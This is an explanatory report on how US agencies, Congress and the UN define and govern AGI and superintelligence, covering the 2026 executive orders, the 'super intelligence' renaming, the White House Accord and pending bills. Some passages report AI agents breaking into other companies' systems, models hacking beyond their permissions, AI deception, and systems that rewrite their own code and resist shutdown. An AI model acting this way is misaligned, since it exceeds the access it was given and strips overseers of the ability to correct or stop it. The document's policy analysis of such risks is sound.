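# Artificial general intelligence as a concern of governments, militaries and the United Nations

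## What do governments mean by AGI and superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all of them. Researchers argued over both terms long before officials took them up. In December 2025 the US Congress told the Department of Defense to form a committee that would plan, among other things, for systems that approach or achieve AGI. A panel convened by former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly has called for a special session on AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and President Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI of every kind "super intelligence". The terms do not mean the same thing in all of these documents, which also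 differ widely in legal force.

### The basic terms

Older AI systems were mostly narrow, so a program that recognised faces could not translate a letter. Popular accounts rank narrow AI lowest. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* places AGI above it, as the equal of a human being, and superintelligence at the top, ahead of people in every domain. This ranking is easy to remember but a little misleading. A system can be far better than any person at one task and worse than a child at another, so there is no single point at which a machine reaches "human level".

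Frontier AI refers to the most capable models at a given time, whether or not they count as AGI. A model drops out of the category as better ones appear. General-purpose AI is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act that covers models able to do a wide range of tasks competently. The definition does not compare them with people, so a mediocre chatbot can qualify.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This might happen with a system less intelligent than an AGI, and might not happen with an AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA, a body of former Assembly presidents), Jerome Glenn (2026) cites a rule of thumb from the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who would shut a system down once it could improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its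 own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. None of these abilities requires a system to match a person across most tasks.

A government can therefore act on one of these matters without acting on the others. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". AGI is not a criterion, so a model could qualify by being excellent at breaking into computers even if it were poor at everything else, but not by equalling good doctors and lawyers.

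Glenn quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, as saying that the panel would mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might plausibly follow from it. The quotation is secondhand, and Glenn advocates UN action on AGI. Still, it shows why a search for one term can miss a dispute about another.

### The definitions compared

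The plainest American definition of AGI is in the U.S. Congress bill *S. 2604* (2025), in which Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. Congress enacted a version of the proposal in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, but renamed the committee and dropped the definition. The enacted text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

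Sanders and Casar went further and defined superintelligence. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) described them as among the leading progressives. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard) summarised the House version of their bill.

| Source | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Congress, S. 2604 (not enacted) | AGI | Systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems |
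| AGORA, section 1535 (law) | AGI | No definition |
| Glenn, slides for the UNCPGA | Early AGI | Equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks |
| | Mid AGI | Rewrites its own code and improves itself recursively |
| | Later AGI | Passes into superintelligence beyond human control |
| The Standard, on the Sanders–Casar bill (not enacted) | Artificial superintelligence | Outdoes human cognition in most fields, or could act in ways that would destroy humanity or strip it of power |

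The word "potential" in Rounds's wording would include a system that does not yet match humans but could with better tools or more training. The word "most" also makes his definition broader than the one DefenseScoop (2025), a trade publication, used when it reported on the final text. That description, borrowed from IBM, says AGI can match people "across any task". A system that beat humans at three quarters of all cognitive tasks would meet Rounds's definition but not IBM's. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Jakub Kraus, 2026) explained the undefined term in a third way, as AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. This test is economic, so a machine might pass it without being much like a mind.

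The lack of a definition of AGI in section 1535 matters less than it first appears, because nothing in the section depends on AGI having arrived. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, and AGI is only one example. Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" but did not explain whether "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence" meant versatile models already on sale or something close to AGI. Without clear definitions, the committee can report that AGI is near or distant depending on the test it chooses. The same vagueness would be a serious fault in a statute that banned a system or attached a penalty to it.

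Glenn's three stages raise a different problem because each is defined by a different criterion. Early AGI is defined by performance, and he notes that some people think it already exists. Mid AGI, which he puts two to five years away, is defined by self-improvement, and he warns that without regulation it might be impossible to switch off. Later AGI is defined by whether humans are still in charge. Two diplomats could therefore cite the same slides, one to say that AGI exists and the other to say that it might escape human control, and be talking about different stages.

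The definitions in the American bills overlap in a similar way. A machine slightly better than people at most cognitive work would be AGI under S. 2604 and at least close to superintelligence under the first half of the Sanders–Casar definition. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for something much further off.

Translation adds to the ambiguity. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is the standard equivalent of AGI. But *tongyong* is also an ordinary adjective meaning "general-use", and Chinese writers apply it to large models that can do many jobs, so the same six characters can mean "general AI" in something like the European sense. Translating the term as "AGI" may make a plan to support versatile chatbots look like a plan to build a machine as able as a person, while translating it as "general AI" may hide an ambition to build such a machine. Only the context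 can show which meaning is intended, for instance whether the passage discusses human-level ability or applications in factories and hospitals. Claims about Chinese policy on AGI that rest on the English version alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

### The American change of name

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service. He said US documents would instead use "super intelligence", which he called the "much more accurate term". Alina Maria Stan (2026) could find no official transcript that day and noted in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that news outlets transcribed the remarks differently. Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according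 to Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Trump signed the executive order a week after the speech, and Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, though they need not alter old regulations, contracts or grants. In the opening section, Trump presents the new name as a response to growing capability, writing that today's systems increasingly represent something more than artificial intelligence. But section 3 defines "SI" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, regardless of capability. Business Today summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives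 that humans have set. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition that Congress could enact and that would reflect the capabilities Trump had praised.

John Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change of name as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), expected confusion because scientists use the word for AI that outperforms people at every conceivable task.

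That confusion makes government attention to AGI harder to study. Before September 2026, a researcher could usefully search federal documents for "superintelligence", because an official who used so unusual a word probably meant machines beyond human ability. Now the word may refer to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts invoices. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that prosperity would come from "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence", by which he plainly meant AI. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Claire Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but it was unclear from the name alone whether the body would deal with superintelligence in the older sense.

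Differences in spelling can't fix the count. Trump's order uses two words and researchers generally use one, but MeriTalk used the single word for Trump's and Kratsios's meaning, and spelling doesn't help with speeches. "AGI" remains a better search term, since the order does not mention it. For American sources after September 2026, however, readers have to tell from what a passage describes which meaning is intended.

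### One model under three definitions

Suppose a company has trained a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It writes software, drafts contracts and solves university mathematics better than most graduates. But it loses track of projects that run for weeks, and people check its work.

Trump's order defines "super intelligence" without any test of ability, so the term clearly covers both the model and the company's spam filter.

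Under S. 2604, whether the model is AGI depends on which cognitive tasks count. If only tasks that fit into an examination count, the model exceeds human intelligence in most of them and is AGI. If running a laboratory or managing a client for a year also counts, it probably falls short, though the word "potential" could still support an argument that it qualifies. Rounds's bill specified no test and assigned nobody to apply one.

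The Sanders–Casar bill has two categories that could apply to the same model. It generally defines an "advanced AI system" as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a proposed new department would adjust every year. The model used three times that much computing, so the company would have to stop training or modifying it until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. It is harder to tell whether the model is also "artificial superintelligence". It does not surpass people across most fields if long projects count, but the second half of the definition concerns whether it could take actions capable of disempowering humanity, and engineers have no agreed way of measuring that. The computing threshold is crude by comparison, since it measures what went into a model and not what the model can do, but a company can work out the figure before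 it starts training.

### What each kind of document can oblige anyone to do

Statutes have the most force. Congress can use them to order an agency to act, forbid a company to act and set prison terms. The Sanders–Casar bill, if enacted, would allow up to 20 years in prison for reckless breaches of some provisions. But a statute can be narrow. Section 1535, which expires at the end of 2027, places duties on the Secretary of Defense and other senior defence officials but none on AI companies.

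An executive order directs the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. In Order 14409, Trump specified that the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, and companies' participation in the order's testing scheme is voluntary. On the change of name, the law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, imposes nothing on private parties and carries no penalty. But in October Trump posted that the White House regards people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", and after the midterm elections he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times, in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis,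 and could be challenged under the First Amendment.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A UN General Assembly resolution is generally only a recommendation to states, although the Assembly can set the UN's budget and create UN bodies, such as the scientific panel. The Security Council can issue binding decisions.

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. Nobody can fine a company just for breaking the accord, but the law firm Arnold & Porter sees several ways it could gain legal force: a regulator could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, customers could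 copy the commitments into contracts, and the promises could become the standard of reasonable care for companies that never signed. Arnold & Porter advises such companies, and no court has yet tested its forecast.

Leaders' declarations, such as the one that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at Bletchley Park in 2023, lack even those indirect routes. A government that ignores a declaration damages its reputation. Expert reports bind nobody. The UNCPGA panel recommended a UN framework convention on AGI, a treaty that would bind the states that joined it, but the recommendation does not commit any government to begin negotiating.

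## How did AGI enter government documents before 2025?

In 2016 the White House advised officials to give AGI little weight in policy. By November 2024 a commission created by Congress was calling for a crash programme to build it. In between, language models became far more capable, prominent scientists and company heads warned of human extinction, and American officials came to see AI as a contest with China. Because the warnings favoured caution and the rivalry favoured speed, documents that treat AGI as possible can recommend opposite policies.

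### The White House in 2016

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, used "General AI" to mean a "notional future AI system" at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. This was a stricter test than the definition in Rounds's 2025 bill, which covered only most tasks. In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called such a system very unlikely within 20 years.

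The Council described some people's fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines far exceeded human intelligence and escaped human control. The Council did not call this impossible, but it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing and fund research into the more distant ones.

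This is a better argument than simple dismissal, but it depends on AGI being a long way off. If it is, an agency that learns to check a self-driving car is building skills it will need later. If AGI is only a few years away, a government that fears losing control of it might want to limit the training of the largest models, which a government worried about privacy would have no reason to do.

The Council's evidence on timing was mixed. Holdren and Smith considered human-level AI very unlikely by 2036, but the Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. The Council warned that such predictions were highly uncertain. It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, which would include its own, were rarely better than coin flips.

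The Council asked for a subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on milestones in AI, for the government to watch progress abroad, and for companies to tell the government if a milestone was likely to arrive soon. Some researchers had suggested watching for a machine that could handle many loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that cleaned a house as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that did the work of several, or "transfer learning", in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. The Council added that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

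Obama said much the same in an interview with Wired. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes him as saying that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show that general intelligence was getting close.

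### Two documents from 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The Commission wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

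AGI had only a small place in this contest. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter on the state of the technology by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, described AI's abilities so far as "narrow and deep" and fundamentally different from those of humans. The commissioners listed "more general" AI as one of several research directions for the coming decade. But they also remarked that few people five years earlier, roughly when Obama's advisers were writing their report, would have predicted programs whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a person's.

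The Commission acknowledged that more general systems might bring new dangers and called for research to keep AI aligned with human values. Its larger requests concerned existing or near-term AI. It wanted the armed forces to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025, and Congress to double non-defence research spending every year until it reached $32 billion. Its forecast for AGI was therefore not very different from the Council's in 2016. The attitude to other countries had changed, since the Council had asked the government only to monitor foreign progress.

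Six months later, Boris Johnson's government addressed AGI more explicitly in the UK's *National AI Strategy* (2021). The strategy said that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. A non-aligned system has goals that conflict with what people want. The strategy conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but added that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field.

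The government paired the sentence with tasks for officials. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, was to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government and check whether the civil service had enough technical expertise. Within about six months, the government was to set up teams to scan for future developments in AI safety. It would also work with defence and security officials and leading researchers to prevent catastrophic risks.

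These tasks were modest, and the passage included no budget for them and no duties for companies. Most of the strategy was about economic growth, and the UK Government promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". Like Obama's advisers, ministers wrote that their first concern was with existing systems. But they also assigned work on the distant risk, which Obama's advisers had treated as a reason to carry on as before.

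### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* describes a preprint in which researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in the model. They reported that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, but acknowledged that it was poor at planning. Still, much of what the Council in 2016 had told officials to watch for had arrived. One model could translate between many languages, write verse in them and program a computer, although no robot could clean a house as well as a person.

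That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the signatories. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had made AGI its mission in its charter.

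The statement gave no argument, did not mention AGI and proposed no law, which probably made it easier to sign. The laboratories continued to build more powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers had already objected to the open letter, arguing that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from the harm that companies were doing with existing systems.

But the warnings reached heads of government. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech in October and said that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity might lose control of AI through what people sometimes called "super intelligence". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet.

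Warnings alone do not explain the change. The National Science and Technology Council had noted in 2016 that influential industry leaders were voicing such fears, but it was not persuaded to change policy. By 2023, some of the people giving the warnings had invented the methods in question, and any minister could try the technology in ChatGPT. Governments outside the West were also paying attention. China's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, and the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI that July.

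### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park opened six days after his speech. The declaration that the United States, China and the other participants endorsed there is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The governments nevertheless addressed fears people associate with AGI. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of difficulty controlling systems that might not act as humans intended. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies suited to their own circumstances. They called on frontier AI companies to be more open about their work and test their models for safety.

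Leaving AGI out probably made the declaration easier to agree on, since a government could sign without taking a position on whether AGI was coming. The omission also makes the declaration weak evidence that 28 countries were worried about AGI. They were worried about the most advanced models, and some may have been thinking only of dangers such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon.

### Caution and speed in 2024

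The comparison with nuclear weapons was used twice in official discussion in 2024, to support opposite policies. In March, Gladstone AI, a private firm, published a report funded by the State Department. The firm warned that advanced AI and AGI could "destabilize global security in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons", according to TIME magazine's account as relayed by OODA Loop. In the worst case, the firm wrote, AI could threaten the human species with extinction. It wanted Congress to outlaw training models above a certain level of computing power. The report was advice from a contractor rather than a statement of government policy.

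President Joe Biden set policy on frontier models in his National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024. He directed the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. The last of these is close to the self-improvement that Glenn uses to define his middle stage of AGI, so the government was preparing to look for one of AGI's supposed hallmarks under another name. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in March 2025 that he didn't love the term AGI but expected systems that fitted it within a couple of years.

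In 2016 the Council had asked companies to keep the government informed. Under the memorandum, government scientists would examine the models themselves if the companies agreed. Biden also directed agencies to adopt AI faster, help foreign experts come to the United States and protect American laboratories from spies. He presented these steps as necessary to stay ahead of strategic competitors. Two years earlier his administration had restricted the export of advanced chips to China.

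The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went much further in November. Its annual report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, a secret programme run by the US Army, this one would apparently have left most of the building to private companies at public expense.

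The Commission loosely defined its goal, AGI, as systems that would be at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only equalled people would meet the first criterion but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Congress would therefore have struggled to tell when the programme had succeeded.

The evidence for a race was thin. The Commission argued that China was catching up with the United States in AI capabilities (Snider, 2024, *The New Cold War*), and one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) found nothing in the report to support Helberg's claim. Good Chinese language models show that Chinese companies can compete, but not that Beijing has a national programme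 to build AGI, let alone that it would win unless the United States had one too.

Even before the Commission reported, people disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. A supporter could cite that possible advantage as a reason for the United States not to wait for proof. The Center for AI Policy's *Nothing hypothetical about genius level AI* quotes Paul Triolo, a business strategist, who complained during an argument over chip exports of a "weird obsession" with the idea that AGI would give whichever country reached it an edge. The Center, which lobbied for AI safety legislation, thought he was too dismissive.

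In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, but concluded that this was a reason not to race. A rival that expected to lose would have a strong reason to attack before the winner finished, they argued, and haste would make the winner more likely to lose control of what it had built. The case for a race therefore needs good evidence that the rival is racing and can't be persuaded to stop, and the Commission had not supplied evidence of either. Even so, the United States might not be safe if it held back while China went ahead. Congress did not create the programme before its session ended in January 2025.

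## What has the US government done about AGI outside defence?

Trump did not adopt the Commission's proposal for a crash programme to build AGI. His civilian policy has promoted AI of every kind, and its main documents do not set AGI as a goal. In 2026 he added measures for models that could help hackers or break into computers without being told to. These measures are binding on federal agencies but mostly voluntary for companies.

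In 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Three days later he issued an order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

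### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention AGI or superintelligence. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". Trump's advisers also wanted faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI.

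Two of the plan's recommendations would nevertheless be useful to a government worried about AGI. It calls for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, because engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly Biden's AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and weapons. Developers take part in such tests by agreement. The plan does not bind companies, because it consists of recommendations to agencies.

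In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Commission had used the same comparison for its AGI programme, but Trump's purpose was narrower. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the system uses the results to choose the next one. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems for the platform, in fields such as nuclear fusion and critical materials.

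The order, which Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) reproduces, opens with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI but does not mention AGI either. The department's targets are discoveries in particular sciences, and it could reach all of them with specialised models that lack general abilities. The mission is therefore poor evidence of a state project to build AGI, although its supercomputers would be useful to one. It might still contribute to AGI, whatever the order calls it, because a machine that can do research might one day do research on AI and so improve itself.

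### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The administration turned to the dangers of frontier models in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, notes that Executive Order 14409 treats AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector". Much of the order directs agencies to secure their own computers, mostly within 30 days. Section 3 concerns the companies that build the models.

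The first step is a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Under the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had until 1 August to develop the test and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult White House advisers and other officials before deciding, and officials may share their assessments with developers. Secrecy is reasonable because a published test would show adversaries what American officials look for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the director has set a sensible threshold.

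A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the public release may come later. The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models, where appropriate, to defend their systems.

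Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected banks on 1 May. It approaches the government in March, learns that the model is over the threshold, and gives federal testers access on 1 April. On 20 April, the testers discover that the model can break into software used by thousands of hospitals. They can warn the company, help repair the software and ask for a delay, but Section 3 does not give them the power to order one. The company was also not required to take part in the procedure.

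The no-licensing clause at the end of the section also covers "preclearance" and permits, so an official cannot cite the order to turn a voluntary preview into a system of approval. Congress could still create a licence, and agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws. The clause also cannot prevent informal pressure, since a company that sells to the government might hesitate to refuse a request from the NSA.

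GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* reports that the signed order is largely the same as a draft that The Washington Post had obtained, except that it cuts the government's preview of AI models from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, likewise found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

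The shorter window of thirty days might be enough to find the flaws a model can exploit, but not to fix them. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a small hospital may take longer to install the fix. Developers had a reason to prefer the shorter period, since a finished model earns nothing until it is released, but this does not prove that they asked for the cut. The order's general design is close to what OpenAI publicly asked the administration for in March 2025, which was a voluntary partnership on national security combined with relief from state laws on frontier models.

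The first results came in mid-July, when the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This was presumably the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump had told the Treasury to form within 30 days. By 3 August the White House had also invited AI companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The framework was probably the voluntary scheme due on 1 August.

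### The September order and the Accord

Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* identifies the order on the name "super intelligence" as Executive Order 14434. The order added no safeguards, and any statutory definition that Kratsios proposes will need an act of Congress to take effect. Trump signed a second order the same day, 29 September, to create America.gov, a website where people will be able to ask an AI system about federal services. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) interprets the two orders as showing a preference for using existing powers over building a new regulatory framework.

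The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also of 29 September, is more about safety. The one-page document is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

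*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, quotes most of the accord's text. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for the accord's four layers of control, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

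| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
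| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

These promises apply whether or not a model counts as AGI, and regardless of how general its abilities are. But the first layer comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in Order 14409. The June order has officials assess how well a model can hack, while the Accord also requires companies to monitor whether it hacks without being asked, and to do so during training, before there is a release to preview. Reuters had already reported cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

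The audits are weaker than they sound. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can choose its own examiner, who will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls can pass if they do what the company intended. The four promises do not oblige a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails, although companies must fix the faults that their auditors and internal teams identify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually make the audits comparable.

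Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, found no new regulatory requirements in the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The companies acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until that happens, a signatory that misses the January deadline will face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for breaking a public promise.

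### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

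Its main task is to write a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role of the federal government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton has already indicated one priority, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, or up to about two weeks later if they began with the group's first work in mid-October.

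The group had work to do sooner, after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described a more active stance by the administration. The following week the group formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

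It is unclear what would happen to a laboratory that did not report an incident. Neither Order 14409 nor the four promises in the Accord require laboratories to report incidents to the federal government, and the task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. Its members do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, so it might act against a signatory that advertised its controls while hiding a failure. By contrast, California enacted a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

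The administration has been trying to limit state laws of this kind. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge them in court. The department has now moved that team's work into its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it established by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement, recommend priorities and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful purposes. That list does not clearly cover a developer that loses control of its own model without breaking any law.

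Clayton's group met the Accord's six signatories on 3 December and settled the dates in the table. According to the White House statement that CNA reported, the participants also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

### Bills in Congress

None of the bills that would impose duties on developers has become law. The most detailed plan for compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to create a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include code, training data and the model's weights (the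 numbers that encode what it has learned). A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

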